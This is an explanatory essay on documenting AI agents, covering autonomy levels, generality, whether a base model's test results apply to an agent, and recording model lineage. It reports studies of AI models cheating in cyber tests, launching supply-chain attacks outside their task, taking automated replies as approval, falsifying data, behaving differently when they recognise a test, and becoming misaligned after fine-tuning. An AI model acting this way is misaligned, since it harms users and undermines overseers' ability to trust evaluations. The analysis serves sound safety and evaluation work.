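Code review would still suit C, because it is cheap and can't cause an accidental payment. C also knows its own tools, so it should score actions better than an outsider could. But the three scores are too coarse for the bank. C's agent would get the middle score for actions because its tools are set up in advance for specific purposes, but an agent whose only tool is a search engine would get the same score. The bank can't see the code, so it would also have to trust C's reading of it. Feng and colleagues add that code reveals little about how an agent and its user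 interact in practice. C's code might show that the agent can ask about an unclear invoice, but not how often it does.

### Measuring real use

Usage records can provide some of the information missing from the code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from tool calls by other companies' agents that run on Claude.

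Anthropic timed "turns" in Claude Code, each running from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

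Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. A card that recorded only the approval setting would make experienced users look less careful than they are.

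Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. About 73% of the calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A bank couldn't rely on the autonomy score alone, because trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Their average risk scores were also close, at 2.2 and 1.7, perhaps because Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. It also can't link a customer's separate requests into a session, or see whether somebody reviews the results later.

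C can see more of its own product than Anthropic can see of its customers' products. It could use its logs to report the share of payments that nobody approved, the longest run without human input, and how often bookkeepers corrected the agent. These figures would show how customers have set up the agent in practice. C would need to choose them carefully, because time is a poor measure of autonomy for a fast agent. Paying 200 invoices in 40 seconds counts as a shorter run than spending an hour on one invoice.

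A new product has no logs, and figures go out of date. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which suggests a company with enough users can repeat such studies fairly often. If C had only a few dozen customers, its figures would also be harder to generalise.

### Tests with help and timed tasks

Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent a level based on the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks while acting as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent passes.

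The result depends on the pass mark. An agent that gets 90% of the tasks right alone and 97% with an approver is at level 5 if the pass mark is 85% and level 4 if it is 95%. More seriously, the test mixes autonomy with skill. If C's agent paid invoices without asking but often paid the wrong amount, it would need a lot of help to pass. It would therefore get a low level, which the bank might find reassuring. But by Feng's definition, an agent designed to pay without asking should be near the top of the scale.

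Timed tasks measure ability more directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon" in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, without human help.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task for a person.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

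One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

According to Anthropic, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, and the model may still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If h is five hours and k is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the model reaches 80% on tasks of 75 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. A bank is likely to care more about the three-minute figure than the five-hour one.

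The figure also depends on scoring rules. METR's June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model. C could badly mislead the bank by putting any of these numbers on a card without its scoring rule. Horizons this long are also slow to check, since 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks for one person on one task.

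A time horizon is only partly a measure of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the length of the tasks a system can do, compared with the time people need, could stand in for goal complexity. But it doesn't show whether anyone has allowed the agent to act alone. Anthropic notes that even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, far below Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon. The two figures measure different things, but Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

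### How general is the agent?

The easiest test of generality is the European Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model, based on training compute and types of output. Model A would qualify, and anyone who knows its compute can check this quickly. But the test gives only a yes or no, and presumably nearly every model behind a current agent passes. It also assesses the model rather than the agent, which C may have restricted to handling invoices or given tools that let it do far more than A could alone.

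The 2024 proposal instead measures generality by the breadth of tasks that a system can do to a stated standard. It cites *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors, which defines generality in nearly the same way and sets its standards by comparison with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th. AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso under this scheme, but only on a narrow range of tasks.

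Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure breadth on its own scale. Level 1 is mastery of one task, level 2 covers a set of closely related tasks, level 3 covers several different domains, and levels 4 and 5 cover most or all human cognitive work. The steps are so large that ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at level 3, though only Claude could operate a computer. Levels 4 and 5 also require an agreed list of human cognitive tasks, because nobody can say what counts as most of them without one.

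Suppose that C tests its finished agent on ten families of tasks and gets these invented results:

| Task family | Success rate | Passes at 80% | Passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Matching invoices to orders | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the ledger | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Writing to suppliers | 93% | Yes | No |
| Translating documents | 91% | Yes | No |
| Summarising contracts | 88% | Yes | No |
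| Searching the web | 84% | Yes | No |
| Writing short programs | 82% | Yes | No |
| Answering tax questions | 71% | No | No |
| Finding flaws in software | 40% | No | No |
| **Families passed** | | **8 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

With a pass mark of 80%, the agent looks like a general assistant, at about level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but with a pass mark of 95% it looks like a specialised bookkeeping program, at level 2. Both descriptions are accurate, so C has to publish the pass mark with the count.

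C could also change the count by dividing the tests into families differently. If it split each of the three bookkeeping families into three, and the agent passed all nine, the result at 95% would rise from 3 of 10 to 9 of 16. The count also depends on chance. If C runs 20 tests per family, an agent with a true success rate of 96% will score below 95% about one time in five.

A high pass mark is right for judging what the agent does reliably, but not what a hijacker could do with it, because a hijacker can keep trying. At a 40% success rate per attempt, six independent attempts give about a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, even though the agent fails that family at both pass marks. C would do better to publish the ten success rates, with the number of tests behind each, and let the bank apply its own standard.

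### One level or a range

A sceptic has plenty of evidence that recording a single level of agency would mislead. One product can cover four or five levels, a customer can change the level with a setting, and two scales can use the same word for different levels. Even trained raters disagreed about what some agents could do. A vendor that wants easy access to the bank would be tempted to report whichever level sounds safest.

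Most of these objections are to the single number. Feng and colleagues propose something more specific, an "autonomy certificate" in which an outside body would state the *maximum* level at which an agent can operate, given a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence for the claimed level, and the certifier would run private tests. If a new tool or model invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to renew it. This is still a proposal, and the certifier would need a better test than the current assisted evaluation.

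C could record similar information now, without a certifier. It should give a level for each function, because a range such as "1 to 5" for the whole product would be accurate and useless. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Ledger Assistant 3.2, model B 1.4, C's standard tools |
| Scale for autonomy | The five user roles of Feng and colleagues |
| Matching invoices and keeping the ledger | Level 4 |
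| Paying suppliers, default setting | Level 4: a person approves every payment |
| Paying suppliers, highest setting | Level 5 for payments up to $2,000 |
| Method for autonomy | C's review of its own code and settings, with no data on use |
| Generality | 8 of 10 task families at 80% and 3 of 10 at 95%, with success rates attached |
| Valid until | C changes the model, tools or approval rules |

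The bank would learn more from "a person approves every payment" than from "level 4", and a permissions record would include that fact. The level is more useful to a regulator, who may have to sort thousands of agents and can't read every vendor's approval rules. The regulator can tolerate an error of one level in the middle of the scale, but less so at the top, where one level is the difference between someone approving the payments and no one approving them.

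The entry also can't show which setting a particular customer has chosen. That choice belongs in the part of the card about the instance. If C doesn't supply the setting, the bank should assume the highest one and plan for an agent that can pay $2,000 at a time with nobody watching.

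## Do a model's test results hold for the agent built on it?

Since C's agent can pay $2,000 with nobody watching, the bank will want to know how it has behaved in tests. The only existing results may be for model A, before B's developer trained it further and C gave it a payment tool. The AI Agent Index found that few vendors publish tests of a finished agent, so a card that left out results for the underlying model would often have none.

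Some people would include those results on C's card because an ability doesn't disappear when somebody puts the model into a product. Others would leave them out because the agent has different training, tools and safeguards, so a good result for A could reassure the bank about a system that nobody has tested. Both arguments are sound, so a bad result for A is probably still relevant to the agent, but a good one may not be.

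The kind of test also matters. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give the system all reasonable help, often with its safeguards off, because a single success can establish that it has the ability. To judge a system's conduct in an alignment evaluation, they have to measure how often it misbehaves.

### What a reader needs to know about one result

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the task was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and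 a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thought that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results, and it described the results as showing minimum capabilities.

Results also depend heavily on the time allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures. A reader who saw that lower score without being told the time limit would have underestimated the model.

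An entry for a test result on an agent card therefore needs at least these details:

| Detail | Mistake that it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Taking a result for A, or for an early version of B, as a result for the current B |
| Scaffold and tools | Assuming that a model tested without tools would do no better with them |
| Effort made to draw out the ability | Mistaking a poor prompt or a small budget for a weak model |
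| Safeguards on or off | Overlooking an ability that a filter concealed, or overestimating what an ordinary user can get |
| Number of runs | Treating a short run of good luck as proof |
| Tester's independence and access | Giving a vendor's quick check the same weight as an outside investigation |
| Date, and the changes that would make the result obsolete | Relying on a result after the system has changed |

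Two groups of researchers have turned requirements like these into reporting standards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They think much of it would also suit other fields, such as cybersecurity. The checklist includes the model version, the safeguards, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. They recommend testing a model both without its safeguards, to imitate an attacker who has got past them, and with them, to show how well they work. A model can still score higher with its safeguards than without them. One OpenAI model did so in two tests, perhaps because the extra training that stopped it refusing requests had also made it less able.

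In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Even the best report on any one test met well under 16 criteria, so the three developers could improve their reports quite easily by copying one another.

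The same study gives an example of how a test's format can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology knowledge, which suggested no progress. That version of the test asked the model to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers used their recommended version, which is harder because the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

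*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on who did the testing and under what conditions. It reviews 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven gave the testers' resources and access to the model, and only three covered how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those three mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model rather than the testers. None of the 20 specified when its results would become obsolete. Staufer and colleagues suggest that substantial fine-tuning, a change in the system's components or a new setting for its use could each be a reason to stop relying on a result. In the bookkeeping example, all three happen after A's tests and before the agent reaches the bank.

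These reviews are fairly old, and reporting has improved in at least one case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had three days with a near-final version of the model and could read the model's reasoning for two of those days. The card also has a change log. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and corrected some of its health scores on 22 September because it had set up the tests wrongly. A vendor that had copied the original scores onto its agent card would have been left with wrong figures, which is a good reason to link to results as well as copying them.

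### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose C sends its agent ten forged invoices and it pays none of them. If the true chance of paying a forged invoice is p, the chance of seeing no payments in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten tries, p is about 26%, so the agent could be paying about one forged invoice in four and C would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

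| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When an agent completes a large number of runs, n, without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by n. If the bank wants to be reasonably sure that the agent pays fewer than one forged invoice in 1,000, it should ask for about 3,000 runs without a failure.

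That is feasible for invoices but not for long tasks. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on AISI's network, 3,000 runs would cost about $1.3 million, so testers tend to use far fewer. In one comparison of two simulated networks, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, an average of about nine runs per model on each network. A model that never did something in nine runs could still do it as often as 28% of the time.

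Successes are much more informative. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate above about 78%, at the same confidence. Even one success in ten shows that the system *can* do the task, if the testers graded it correctly. This is one reason to treat good and bad news about a model differently.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If C sends the same forged invoice 3,000 times, it will learn little about how the agent handles other forged invoices. The calculation also applies only to the system that C tested, so the 3,000 runs don't cover the product after C replaces B.

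### Further training can weaken good behaviour

The developers of a model usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who fine-tunes it may weaken that training without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed early on that training on harmless, commonly used datasets could make a model less safe, though not as much as training on harmful ones. Models from then are long out of date, but the finding is relevant to B, whose developer only wanted it to handle invoices well.

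*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions that had nothing to do with code. This happened in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they trained a model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. So the code itself was not the cause, and someone who inspected only the code could have missed the problem.

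Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", and later work has confirmed it and found that it varies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to produce the effect, with matching harmless datasets as controls. The measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the details of the training. Two fine-tunes with the same overall rate can also misbehave in entirely different ways, so a card with only one "misalignment score" could miss the kind of misalignment that matters to the bank.

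The researchers chose data that would provoke the effect, so these rates are not estimates for an ordinary commercial fine-tune. If B's developer used honest invoices, the fine-tuning seems more likely to have slightly weakened B's refusals than to have made it praise dictators. But C can't check this if it doesn't know what D's outputs contained. AISI's results on cheating also suggest that differences in training matter even among models from careful developers. In one set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often than others. AISI concluded that how often a model cheats depends a lot on the specifics of its training.

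The original model still gives some clues to how its fine-tunes will behave. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The "persona" study traced the effect to a pattern already present in the model. When the researchers suppressed this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. It might therefore become possible to test a base model for its tendency to go wrong under further training, but for now a good conduct result for A gives the bank little assurance about B.

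Even a developer's own updates can undo earlier gains. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it changed both models' thresholds for refusing high-risk requests after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that people could more easily talk the models out of refusing. If OpenAI has to retest jailbreak resistance for each version, B's developer presumably does too.

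### The same model in a different setup

C's scaffold can change the agent's conduct even if nobody retrains the model. OpenAI measured this in simulated offices, where its models used email, web browsers and sales software, and the testers had made mistakes easy. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

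| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made about a fifth as many unauthorised transactions with the policy as without it. The policy also made the choice of model matter much less, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was more than five times GPT-6 Astra's without the policy but less than twice as high with it. Users of OpenAI's products get the policy by default. A vendor that builds its own scaffold may have to write one, so it can't assume that the rates measured with the policy apply to its agent.

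These comparisons are between two versions of an agent, not between an agent and a chatbot. An agent can also take a harmful action and then decline the request in its reply, which a chatbot can't do. OpenAI has separate tests for agents that grade their actions as well as the final reply. A high refusal rate in conversation would not show what C's agent does with its payment tool.

AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on a few words in its instructions. AISI gave the model hard cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Some runs ended in a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), which was outside the task. According to OpenAI, this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled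 it out more explicitly. With only two cases in 500, the true rate under the more explicit instructions could still be as high as about 1.3%.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives figures from AISI's own account that are higher than OpenAI's. In that account, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. It is unclear why the figures differ, but the two accounts may cover different sets of runs or count different things as an attack. A card that quoted either account's figure without its source and conditions would make the rate look more precise to the bank than it is.

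AISI ran these tests with the model's cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous activity, turned off. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's service would normally have these filters in place, so the rates probably overstate what its agent would do. Model A's weights, however, are public, and people who download them don't get any filters that A's developer runs on its own service. Results without external filters are therefore more realistic for B, which descends from the downloaded A, unless C has added its own filters.

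AISI's test also revealed a problem that C could easily reproduce. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many scaffolds presumably send an automatic reply when no user is present. If C's does, its agent might ask whether to pay a doubtful invoice, receive a stock answer and then pay, and no test of A or B alone would detect this.

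Some faults exist only in the assembled product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time. The team at first thought that the product's security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. The flaws became dangerous only in combination with an agent that could be fooled, so testing the software and the model separately would have missed the danger.

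### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it has noticed that it is in one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had the opportunity to sabotage safety research. They analysed whether each model could tell a test from real use. They could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but not GPT-5's. This access matters because the chain of thought is often the only visible sign of awareness.

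Apollo Research's results for GPT-6 Astra show that even a very large number of runs doesn't solve this problem. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. By the calculation above, 10,000 runs give a precise estimate of GPT-6 Astra's rate. But across Apollo's tests, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

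OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of its coding agent and had each model produce the next step with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was similar, at 57%. Awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, although this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. GPT-6 Astra still showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

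A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also cast doubt on bad results, though it seems to weaken them less than reassuring ones. GPT-6 Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised one, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But OpenAI points out that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their instructions. An agent that emptied an account because it thought the money was fake would still harm the bank.

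The problem may be getting worse, since OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. C is better placed than most testers because it can make its tests look almost exactly like ordinary work. It could mix forged invoices into copies of real customers' files, run the agent in its normal scaffold, and direct any payments to an account that C controls.

### Why a base model's bad results still matter

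Most of the evidence so far counts against applying A's results to C's agent. The case for applying them concerns dangerous abilities. If testers have shown that A can break into a company network, the bank should suspect that B can too, even if nobody has tested B for it.

B's developer started with A's weights and changed them with a small amount of extra training, which in the earlier example took 0.5% of the computation that A's developer had used. There is no particular reason why training on invoices should erase A's knowledge of networks. Even deliberate removal is unreliable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to recover dangerous knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

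Later additions can also make a model more capable than it was in the original test. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which techniques such as training in tool use or a better scaffold each raised a model's benchmark scores enough to match those of much larger models. They consider this especially important for models with public weights, because so many people can keep improving them. A test run on A last spring may therefore understate what an agent built on A can do today.

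This reasoning supports only a presumption. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things its developer didn't care about, and the OpenAI model that scored lower without its safeguards may be an example. A large study that ran the same dangerous-capability tests on base models and many of their fine-tunes would make the presumption firmer. But C can copy a warning from A's system card with almost no effort, and a bank that ignored the warning would be assuming that B's developer had removed the ability by accident.

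If nearly all agents are built on a few capable models, cards that list every ability could nearly all have the same alarming list, and readers would learn to skip it. This risk is smaller if each warning names a specific ability and the conditions of the test, so that the bank can compare it with the agent's tools and permissions. An agent with no network access beyond the bank's payment service can do little with A's ability to break into networks, but the same warning is much more serious for an agent that can run its own code on the open internet.

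### Which results an agent may inherit

On this evidence, an agent's card can repeat the base model's bad test results as warnings, but it should include good results only after someone has tested the agent itself.

| Result for the base model | Entry on the agent's card | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| It did something dangerous | Inherited as a warning | A test of the agent that is at least as demanding, with safeguards off and enough runs |
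| It couldn't do something dangerous | Not tested | A test of the agent with its own scaffold and tools |
| It refused harmful requests | Not tested | A test of the agent's replies and actions |
| An attacker got past its refusals | Inherited as a warning | The same attack and some new ones, tried on the agent |
| It kept to its instructions | Not tested | A test in realistic work, with a check for evaluation awareness |
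| It acted against its instructions | Inherited as a weaker warning | The same scenario, tried on the agent |

Warnings about conduct are weaker than warnings about ability because developers can train a model to behave better, and often do. In one test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted decoy systems that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra made none. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary in real use. But it suggests that an old warning about conduct can go out of date, whereas an old warning about ability is more likely to be too mild.

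If only the base model was tested, the correct entry on the agent's card is "Not tested", even if the model did very well. The vendor can still link to the base model's report, as long as the card makes clear that the result is for a different system.

The rule has to be looser for a model like D, which B's developer used only as a source of training data. Some of D's skills may have passed to B, so D's dangerous abilities are a reason to examine B more closely. But B contains none of D's weights, and D may be far more capable than B. The card could list warnings about D separately and describe them as risks that B may share, rather than risks it is presumed to share. The bank could not rely on D's good results as evidence about B.

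The same approach works for changes that C makes without replacing the model. If C adds a tool, earlier results showing that the agent couldn't do a task are out of date, because it may now be able to. If C introduces new instructions or approval rules, it should repeat its conduct tests. If it removes a filter, it should repeat any test that it ran with the filter on. In each case, the earlier warnings stay until somebody has tested the agent properly. The rule depends on knowing which models the agent descends from, which C may not be able to prove.

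### C's card and the bank's decision

Suppose that the available results for Ledger Assistant 3.2 are as follows. All of them are invented.

| System tested | Tester and date | Conditions | Result | Status on C's card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A 2.0 | An outside laboratory, March 2026 | Attack tools, safeguards off, 20 runs of up to 24 hours | Took over a simulated company network in 3 runs | Inherited warning |
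| Model A 2.0 | The same | The same, on a harder network, 10 runs | No success | Not tested |
| Model A 2.0 | A's developer, March 2026 | Conversation only, 500 requests to help with fraud | Refused 98% | Not tested |
| Model D | D's developer, May 2026 | Code-analysis tools, safeguards off, 100 tasks | Found serious software flaws in 60 | Possible warning |
| Model B 1.4 | B's developer, June 2026 | No scaffold, 2,000 invoices | Read 99% correctly | Background only, not a safety result |
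| Ledger Assistant 3.2 | Company C, September 2026 | Standard scaffold, no human approval, 1,000 varied forgeries | Paid 50 | Current result |

Under the rule, C's card includes the network test, even though it concerned another company's model, and does not put the "98% refusal rate" at the top. The refusal figure comes from conversations with a model that B's developer has since retrained, and it does not cover actions. The three successes on the network remain relevant because nothing in the later training or testing suggests that B has lost the ability.

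The ten failures on the harder network are weak evidence of a limit, even for A. They are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26% in the same setup, and a longer time limit or a better scaffold could raise that rate. It would be wrong for C to enter "cannot break into well-defended networks".

The bank can act on the network warning without knowing whether it is true of B, by giving the agent a login that reaches only the payment function. A hijacker then couldn't use that login to explore the bank's other systems. The warning about D also supports this precaution but adds little to the case for it.

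The forged invoices are more urgent. The agent paid 50 of 1,000, so the true rate is likely to be roughly 4% to 6.5%, which is far too high for payments without approval. The bank could require a person to approve every payment until C improves the agent. If the next version pays none of 1,000 new forgeries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The bank might then allow small payments without approval, and raise the limit only after the agent pays none of 3,000 forgeries. It would also want someone other than C to choose some of the forgeries, since C could otherwise train the agent on the test invoices.

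This division of labour also suits C's budget. If a forged-invoice run costs 10 cents, 3,000 runs cost $300, so C can afford to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the tools or the approval rules. Testing the agent's ability to attack networks could cost hundreds of dollars per run and would need specialists. C can leave that test to the laboratories that study A, unless it wants to remove the inherited warning.

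## Can the dependencies be recorded completely and checked?

C can apply the rule for inheriting test results only if it knows which models its agent descends from. It knows that the agent runs on B because it installed B. For A and D, it has to rely on what B's developer declares, if the developer declares anything. Records of public models suggest that developers leave out much of this information. Checking what they do declare is easier than one might expect, if the examiner can open the models' files.

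### Graphs of models, datasets and products

The 2024 proposal suggests recording dependencies with an ecosystem graph. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a graph whose nodes are datasets, models and applications. An arrow runs from one node to another if developers needed the first to build the second. For example, an arrow runs from LAION-5B, a dataset of images from the web, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and another runs from Stable Diffusion to an image-editing product. By March 2023 the graph had 356 arrows and 262 nodes from 63 organisations.

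Every node has its own card. The basic fields include the name, organisation, creation date and size. Others record how the developers built the asset, listing its dependencies, quality control and, for models, training time and hardware. The rest cover its use, including who has access, the licence, intended and prohibited uses, how to report a problem and, for applications, known failures. Each entry needs a public source and a maintainer's review.

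Like the AI Agent Index, the graph distinguishes between kinds of missing information. Bommasani and colleagues write "unknown" for a fact that must exist but that nobody has disclosed, and "none" for one that they looked for and couldn't find. A card that records ancestry also needs a "trained from scratch" entry for models without a parent. The graph groups the sizes of a model such as GPT-3 into one node to stay readable, but the bank would need separate nodes because a flaw may affect only one version.

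If a path of arrows leads from model A to a product, A is the product's ancestor and the product is A's descendant. Suppose that the graph around C's agent looks like this:

- A leads to B, and B leads to C's Ledger Assistant.
- D leads to a dataset of D's outputs, which also leads to B.
- A leads to A-Lite, a compressed copy that another company uses in an app for scanning receipts.
- A leads to L, a model fine-tuned on contracts. A third company has merged L with B to make model M, and it sells a contract-review agent that runs on M.

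Now somebody finds a flaw in A. The bank starts with A's immediate descendants, which are B, A-Lite and L. Their descendants are Ledger Assistant, the receipt app and M, and the contract reviewer descends from M. So three products may have the flaw.

If each product's card named only the model it runs on, a search for "A" would find none of the three. The bank could still trace the dependency on A by reading the card for each model in turn, but a single blank field can hide the connection. If B's developer had left out A, the bank would miss Ledger Assistant, although it would still find the contract reviewer through L.

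Bommasani and colleagues compare this with car recalls. When a batch of brakes is faulty, manufacturers recall the cars fitted with them, and when several makes of car have the same fault, investigators can look for a shared part. US regulators have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that anything similar would happen if someone found poisoned data in LAION-5B, because no organisation was responsible for telling everyone downstream. They also found it more natural to record what an asset was built from than what others had built on it, since a popular model keeps gaining descendants. It therefore makes sense for C to list ancestors, and for a registry to follow those links in reverse when it needs to warn people.

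### Kinds of dependency

All the arrows in such a graph look the same, but the relationships behind them are quite different. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights before further training, compression or merging. Sharing an architecture or code isn't enough. That definition covers the first four rows of this table, but an agent card needs all six:

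| Relationship | What the developer does | What the card should add |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains an existing model further, changing its weights | The parent's exact version and the amount of added training |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone | A hash for the original and another for the adapter |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | Every parent, with its proportion |
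| Compressed copy | Stores the same weights less precisely, to save memory | The original's version and the compression method |
| Training on outputs | Trains a model on text that another model wrote | The other model's version and its own base model |
| Call over an API | Sends requests to a model on its developer's servers | The dated version, and when someone last confirmed it |

The first five are facts about the past. B will always be a fine-tune of A 2.0, whatever A's developer does next. But an agent that calls a model over an API (a connection between programs) continues to depend on it, and the model's developer can change the model without changing its name. The entry for such a model can therefore become false even if the vendor hasn't changed the product. A vendor can also switch from one API to another in minutes.

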